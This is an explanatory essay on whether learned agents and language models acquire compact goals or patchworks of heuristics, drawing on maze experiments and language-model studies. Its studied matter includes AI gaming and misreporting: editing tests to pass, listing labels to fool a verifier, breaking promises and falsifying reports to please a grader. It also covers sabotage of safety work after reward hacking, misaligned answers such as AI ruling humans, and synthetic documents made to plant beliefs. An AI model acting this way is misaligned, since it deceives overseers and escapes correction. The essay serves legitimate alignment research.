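Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested preferences much more systematically. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals, with one agent trained on each. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which gave 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze that had no effect on reward.

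The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

They scored the objects with the Elo system, which chess organizations use to rank players. Each object gets one number, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

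$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

If one option leads another by 200 points, the agent has a 76% chance of choosing it. If A leads B by 200 and B leads C by 200, the agent should choose A over C 91% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

For each agent, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would prefer in the rest. Excluding pairs that were nearly tied, 89.73% of the predictions were correct. This is notable because training had never rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects.

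Consistent choices don't show that an agent has learned a single intended goal. Suppose an agent gives 3 points to any cross and 1 point to anything red. It will rank a red cross above a blue cross, a blue cross above a red ring, and a red ring above a blue ring. These choices are consistent, but they come from two separate attractions. If the designers wanted only red crosses, this agent would misbehave whenever no red cross was present.

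Brown and Young's figures suggest that most of the preferences had roughly this form. They measured how far predicted choice frequencies were from the real ones. The table shows their results as percentages, where 0% is random guessing and 100% is the fit from giving each agent a separate score for every object.

| Basis for the prediction | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|
| A separate score for each object, fitted to the agent's choices | 100% |
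| A sum of colour and shape scores, fitted to the agent's choices | 88% |
| The agent's training history | 79% |
| The same history, ignoring the order of the goals | 78% |
| The last training goal only | 59% |

Adding up separate feature scores explains most of the pattern in an agent's choices. Combinations of features may explain the remaining 12%, but some of that gap would appear even if combinations had no effect, because 24 scores can fit the choices more closely than ten can.

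The test could also have hidden a patchwork of heuristics, because it averages each preference over 100 mazes with the objects in random positions. The mouse that preferred nearby cheese would get a stable score on such a test, even though its choice depended on the maze. Detecting this dependence would require comparing choices at different distances.

### Predicting preferences from training

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young attribute this to their type of network, which scans an image for local patterns and which other researchers had found to classify objects by shape. But the influence of each shape and colour varied. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were black too. In the yellow gem experiment,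 colour influenced the agent more than shape did, partly because the lines were often invisible to it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the original images made the lines invisible about half the time, and the gems only about a fifth of the time.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. And an early goal could block a later one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross became more attracted to red, but was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists see the same effect in animals. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

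The researchers' model explains both effects by assuming that training stops changing an agent's preferences once its goal is valuable enough. An object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises this sum to a fixed target, and features that are easier to learn receive more of the increase. If we ignore the smaller effects that features have on one another, a feature *i* of the goal gains

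$$\Delta v_i = (\text{target} - \text{current value of the goal}) \times \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j},$$

where *s* is the feature's strength and the sum covers the goal's colour and shape. The fitted target is about 1.43. The fitted strengths are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. The next table applies this simplified formula, starting from zero.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
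|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

In the second row, training on the red diamond has already given red a value of 0.80. The red cross therefore starts more than halfway to the target, and "cross" gains only part of the remaining difference. In the last row, the two goals have nothing in common, so the second stage doesn't change the values of blue and diamond.

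The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents and predicted the choices of agents left out of the fitting almost as well. A version fitted only to one-goal agents predicted the choices of two-goal agents much better than guessing. The order of the goals added little to the predictions overall, as the first table shows, although it could matter a lot for particular pairs.

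In this model, training on one object makes others attractive to the extent that they resemble it. This is closer to analogy than to a rule with sharp boundaries, but it is also compact, because ten numbers determine the value of all 24 objects, including ones the agent has never seen. So neither side of the argument about compact goals and patchworks fully describes these agents.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. This matters less for averages over many agents than for individual examples, which might come out differently on a second run.

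### Training on the levels where goals part

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formally that good performance in training isn't enough to determine which goal an agent has learned. If two goals have the same best policies in the training environments, and the training method could produce any agent that performs optimally there, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Developers must therefore either influence which solutions the learner favours or train it in situations where the two goals require different behaviour.

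*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. Ordinary training maximizes the agent's average score over a fixed mix of levels. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent is trained to keep its highest regret small.

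Suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. Real training never finds a perfect policy, so suppose it stops at a policy within 0.02 of the best average. It could then stop at the corner-seeking policy. If the cheese is somewhere else in 90% of levels after training, the mouse's average falls to 0.1. The paper's first theorem is that this kind of failure is possible, but not guaranteed, under ordinary training whenever the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals (here 0.01) is no larger than the tolerance (here 0.02).

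The adversary would choose only levels with the cheese away from the corner, where the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1. A mouse that always takes the best route to the cheese has no regret on any level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. By the second theorem, training that gets within 0.02 of this minimum produces a mouse whose average regret is at most 0.02 on any later mix of levels. The theorem assumes that the adversary can produce the levels that matter, that the reward is correct on them and that the agent can see the whole level.

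Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both methods on three small grid games. They varied the share of levels that separated the goals, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% of such levels to learn the intended goal in two games and about 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The best one, which also made edited copies of difficult levels and used the exact regret, was very robust in all three games, even at 0.001%.

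Developers rarely know the best possible score, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest score the agent had ever achieved on a level. This failed badly in a game with keys and chests. The levels that mattered had many keys and few chests, but agents rarely did well on them by chance, so the estimated regret was too low. The method with edited levels then did worse than ordinary training. If no training levels separated the goals, the adversary could succeed only when its edits could create levels that did.

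The researchers also tested one agent from each training method on a single maze layout, with the cheese in 122 different positions. As the training improved, the agents succeeded at more of these positions. This gradual change looks more like learning position by position than like a sudden switch from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese. It could also have other causes, such as some positions being harder to reach. Still, the result suggests that an agent can pass a test that moves the cheese to a few new positions and still go to the corner in other mazes.

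### From mazes to larger systems

These agents knew much less than a modern AI system. Most began with random weights and learned only from images of a game, so they had no existing concept of "cheese" or "coin" that could have made the intended goal easier to learn. They also had no concept of a developer or a grader, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a system might behave well only during tests.

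The designers also chose which features could distinguish the goals. Brown and Young could list every colour and shape, yet even in that simple world the yellow-line agents had used a property of the image that nobody set out to test. An assistant's training can reward honesty, pleasing the user and avoiding complaints all at once, and there is no complete list of the features that could distinguish those goals.

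The same difficulty arises with minimax regret outside a game. To stop the household robot from hiding documents, its designers would need a simulator that can put a passport application on the floor and a reward that penalizes pushing it under the sofa. If the reward checks only whether the floor is clear, a robot that hides the application has zero regret, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing that room.

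## Experiments on goals and values in language models

Unlike the maze agents, a large language model is trained on a lot of text about how companies train AI systems, and it can reason about its *grader*, the process that scores its answers. It could therefore earn high reward either by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, we can't tell from the model's answers which aim it has.

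### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The two aims would lead to different answers if the model believed that its grader and its developers wanted opposite things. Stating this in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may take it for a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a model that sided with users over the grader because it expected graders to reward that. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training:

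1. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one of two interchangeable coding styles, such as building a list in a single line instead of with a loop.
2. A language model turned the description into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, memos and news articles. These covered what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on it, since the model might simply have imitated that.
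3. They made a matching set of documents in which someone else, such as the users of coding assistants, prefers loops.
4. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on both sets. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader rewards loops and users prefer single lines.
5. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the single-line style.

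The first copy should write more loops than the second if the model aims to satisfy users, and fewer if it seeks reward.

The documents about users are necessary because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. This happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured the single-line style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

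The method is somewhat like a made-up-word test. The preferences are invented, so the model can't determine which style to use from a habit that earned reward in earlier training.

### Keeping a promise

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, taken from a training run for capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

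| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. At 87% the odds of breaking the promise are 87 to 13, and at 9% they are 9 to 91, so the odds are 68 times as high. For coding styles, Højmark and colleagues report the logarithm of this ratio,

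$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates of a behaviour when the grader rewards it and when the grader rewards its opposite. They prefer this to a difference in percentages because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further. For the promise, Δ is about 0.7 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one.

The 9% is more informative than the 87%. The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

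The tests of coding style suggest that the change is specific to graders. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints and ran them on 14 sets of tasks. Copies of later checkpoints sided more often with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When any two of those three conflicted, choices changed little across checkpoints, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

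Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks the models could pass by editing the tests. They measured how much each model's use of single-line lists changed with the style the grader supposedly preferred. This difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning only "edit the test file" would not explain why a model adapts its style to the grader's preference.

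### How far does it reach?

These results are evidence for a rule-like goal on short programming tasks, because the models adjusted to preferences that no earlier training could have taught them. They don't show that the models pursue the same goal in everything they do. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model might think about graders when it works on code but, in ordinary conversation, rely on habits that usually satisfy users. Even within programming, the increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

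o3 could have a broad rule that covers only part of a longer list of heuristics. A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* holds roughly this view, that o3 wants to "solve the task" only in certain coding contexts.

The researchers examined other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer and so having more chance to recall them, and found that none accounted for the results. The documents about one authority may also have been more convincing than those about another, which would bias the comparison between authorities but could not easily explain a change from one checkpoint to the next. A bigger limitation is that the trend comes from a single training run. The method also doesn't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a way to protect some other aim.

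Newer models show signs of similar behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of attention to graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This test is closer to an ablation, and suggests that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

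A model can solve a task by listing answers even if its goal is not a list of heuristics. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to find a logical rule that explained some examples. The training check rewarded outputs that gave the right label for each example, and the trained models stopped looking for rules and listed the labels instead. A model might do this because it has the single aim of passing the check, or because it learned a local habit that earned reward on this kind of puzzle. Changing the models' beliefs about the check might help to distinguish these explanations.

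### The attempt on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji used this method to compare Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers, and found no increase in reward-seeking.

The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or may have trained on tasks where thinking about the grader didn't help, which would fit the toy models of how strategies spread. But the method may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up doesn't work.

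It would help to have a positive control, such as a copy of Olmo 3 trained to please its grader, to check whether the same documents reveal that goal. Højmark and colleagues ran this kind of control with three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority. They mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the extra training may not have fully overcome that.

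### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour well outside that task. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to ordinary programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set.

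*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational, so insecure code alone doesn't explain it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), such models can still refuse directly harmful requests while giving more misaligned answers to open-ended questions, which means they haven't simply lost their safeguards.

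In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect with text. They fine-tuned models from three families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports. Each kind of data made the models misaligned on other subjects, even when training adjusted only a very small number of parameters added to the model.

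This is surprising because a narrower solution would fit the same data. A model could learn to give bad advice about medicine and stay the same everywhere else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, set out to produce such a model. They added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects:

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}},$$

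where *λ* sets how much the penalty counts and *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the original's. For example, suppose the original answers some question safely 99% of the time and harmfully 1% of the time. One standard way of calculating the divergence gives 0.003 if the new model is safe 98% of the time and 0.18 if it is safe 80% of the time, so a large shift costs far more than a small one.

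With the penalty, the researchers trained a model that gave bad advice almost only about medicine, so the network can represent the narrow solution. But the general solution fitted the medical data better for a given size of change to the weights, and random disturbances to those weights harmed it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted towards the general one.

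Varma and colleagues also explain grokking mainly by efficiency. Here the general solution is probably efficient because the model had learned most of it before fine-tuning began. Its original training text contains many careless and malicious characters, so it already represents what they have in common. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a "misaligned persona" feature inside the model controls the effect. Making the model act like a careless or malicious character on every topic may then take only a small change. Limiting that behavior to medicine requires an added condition, which doesn't improve the fit if all the training examples are about medicine.

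### How broad is broad?

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) looked for other solutions by varying the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong alternative that fitted the training data equally well and left the model better aligned outside that task. This is consistent with the account above, but a failed search over learning schedules doesn't rule out that training could produce such a solution.

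Zhang and colleagues also stress that the misalignment varies from question to question. They could predict a question's alignment score after fine-tuning from the model's internal activity on that question before fine-tuning. The pattern is more like a general push whose effect depends on how the model already treated each question. A rule that applied equally to every question would not produce such differences.

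Answers to open-ended questions suggest that narrow fine-tuning teaches a model something more like a rule than a list of bad medical answers, but most answers stay acceptable and the change has no clear boundary. Part of the change may also be that fine-tuning weakens what safety training taught, so the model falls back on a mixture of older behaviours without acquiring a new aim. The examples with secure code show that fine-tuning alone doesn't cause this, but fine-tuning on bad behaviour might.

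### Is this overregularization?

In a fine-tuned model, a general pattern overrides behaviour that was right before, much as a child who used to say "went" starts to say "goed". Both the model and the child could have kept the earlier behaviour as an exception. For both, an average over many cases hides large differences between individual cases.

The two learners get different evidence, though. A child learns *-ed* from hundreds of verbs and keeps hearing "went". The fine-tuning data cover only one subject, so they neither show that the pattern applies to other subjects nor contradict it there. The breadth of the model's generalization must therefore come mainly from what it learned earlier. Nothing in the data corrects the overgeneralization, either. The penalty that Soligo and colleagues used supplies that correction, as hearing "went" does for a child, by pulling the model back toward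 its old answers.

"Goed" is also exactly the error the rule predicts. Nobody can say in advance precisely what a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice should answer when asked about its hopes for the future. Researchers usually have another model judge how harmful each answer is, so unlike Kirov and Cotterell, whose network produced "throwed", they can't check whether every error follows from one operation.

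Learning to cheat can have similar effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to exploit flaws in their reward. At about the same point in training, the models began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced some of these results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and a small Olmo model was among the most misaligned they trained. Olmo models can therefore pick up broad bad tendencies from reinforcement learning, at least when the training rewards cheating.

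### Training good behaviour in one field

Good behaviour learned in one field might spread to others, as bad behaviour can. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated conversations that called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of 12 fields, such as health or law. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

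The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests, most of which other people had designed for other purposes. Its scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three, in the statistical sense.

A version that used only conversations about health is the better test of breadth. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. On the general misalignment questions from Betley, Tan and colleagues, its gain was small and could have been due to chance.

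The rewards mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven. The model rewarded for the traits also refused more often, in 23.9% of answers on the alignment tests compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. Refusals explain only part of the gain, because on questions that both models answered, the model rewarded for the traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

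Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had received the trait training and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far their scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment questions | 0.36 | 0.08 |
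| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got much worse at medicine, but the damage spread less to other topics in the trait-trained model. It seems to have learned the bad advice more as an exception, while the other model seems to have learned it more as a general pattern. So whether a model learns a rule or an exception from the same examples may depend on its earlier training. But the researchers note that any long period of reinforcement learning might have this effect, because the comparison model had none.

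### One trait, several, or a good guess about the grader

Transfer from health to programming is hard to explain with a list of local habits, so these results suggest that the models learned something broad, though not necessarily one compact goal. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of many OpenAI models on many alignment tests and found an average correlation between two tests of only 0.11. A single underlying factor could explain 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Good behaviour in these models therefore has some common source, but that source doesn't explain most of the variation.

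Reward-seeking could also produce the transfer. A model that learned from the health conversations that graders now reward honesty and caution would act that way wherever it expected a grader, including on programming tests. The 16 tests that drew on real users' conversations give some evidence against this, because the model improved on 14 of them. Its average gain on those 16 was only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 over the whole set, but the tests measure different things, so the smaller gain may have nothing to do with how much they look like tests. The method of Højmark and colleagues would be more direct. It could show whether a trait-trained model stays honest when it believes that its grader rewards flattery and its developers want honesty.

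In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results on the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, using their own data because OpenAI had not released its data. The effects were much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. If so, broad transfer may depend on a gap between how a model behaves and what it already knows about good behaviour.

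### Do a model's preferences fit one scale?

We can also ask a model directly which of two outcomes it prefers and see whether its answers are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering*, with outcomes that ranged from sums of money to the saving of lives. They gave each outcome an average value *μ* and a variance *σ*², and fitted these numbers to the model's choices so that

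$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If *A* is worth 1 more than *B* and both variances are 1, the model should choose *A* about 76% of the time. This is close to the chess-style scoring that Brown and Young used for maze agents, except that each outcome also has its own uncertainty.

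Such scores fitted the choices of larger language models better. Larger models less often had circular preferences, such as preferring *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. They also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. Some preferences were disturbing, such as valuing the lives of people from different countries unequally.

With 500 outcomes, a single scale can replace 124,750 pairwise preferences with 500 values. But those values are still a list, and the goal would be compact in the way that matters for new situations only if a few principles generated them, much as ten numbers for colours and shapes accounted for most of the maze agents' choices.

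Critics have questioned whether models' preferences exist independently of how researchers ask about them. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in a question's format could greatly alter the preferences models expressed. A model's apparent preference for people from one country over another could also largely disappear when it had the option of saying it valued them equally.

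Averaging can hide this kind of instability. Researchers show the model each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of order. A model that always picks the first outcome will then choose each one half the time, as if it had judged them equally good. Its answers would fit the scale well, even though they depended entirely on the order of the outcomes.

The finding therefore suggests a rule-like set of values when models make forced choices between short descriptions, but the critics' results suggest a patchwork of heuristics once the wording varies. Larger models may also be more consistent because they know better which outcomes people usually prefer, and they can report this without pursuing those outcomes when they act. A stricter test would fit the values to choices under one wording, then check whether they predict the model's choices under another wording and its actions when it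 carries out a task.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Preferences are only one place to look for consistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes. If a powerful model fails, will it fail in the same direction each time, as we would expect if it pursued the wrong goal, or in a different way each time? They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the error into two parts. In its simplest form the division is

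$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. The researchers define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. The invented models below all answer a question whose right answer is 100.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
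|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the real experiments, incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often equally or less consistent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

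That conclusion seems too strong, because incoherence measures only variance's share of the error. If squared bias falls from 9 to 0.5 in a better model and variance falls from 1 to 0.5, total error drops from 10 to 1, yet incoherence rises from 10% to 50%. The remaining bias could still come from a goal that does great harm on rare occasions.

Incoherence also doesn't correspond neatly to the difference between a rule and a list. If a model always makes the same arithmetic mistake, its error is all bias, but it has no unusual goal. A reward-seeking model that guesses differently each time about what the grader will reward would have high variance, even though its goal is compact. Most of the tasks tested knowledge or skill, so we would expect errors to come more from difficulty than from the model's goals. Difficult tasks also tend to need longer reasoning.

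To tell whether a model has learned a rule or a list of heuristics, it would be more useful to compare variance within a setting with variance between settings. A household robot might keep loose paper in every home and throw it away in every office. If it did the same thing each time a test was repeated, its incoherence would be zero in both places, and only comparing the two would show that its behaviour depends on where it is.
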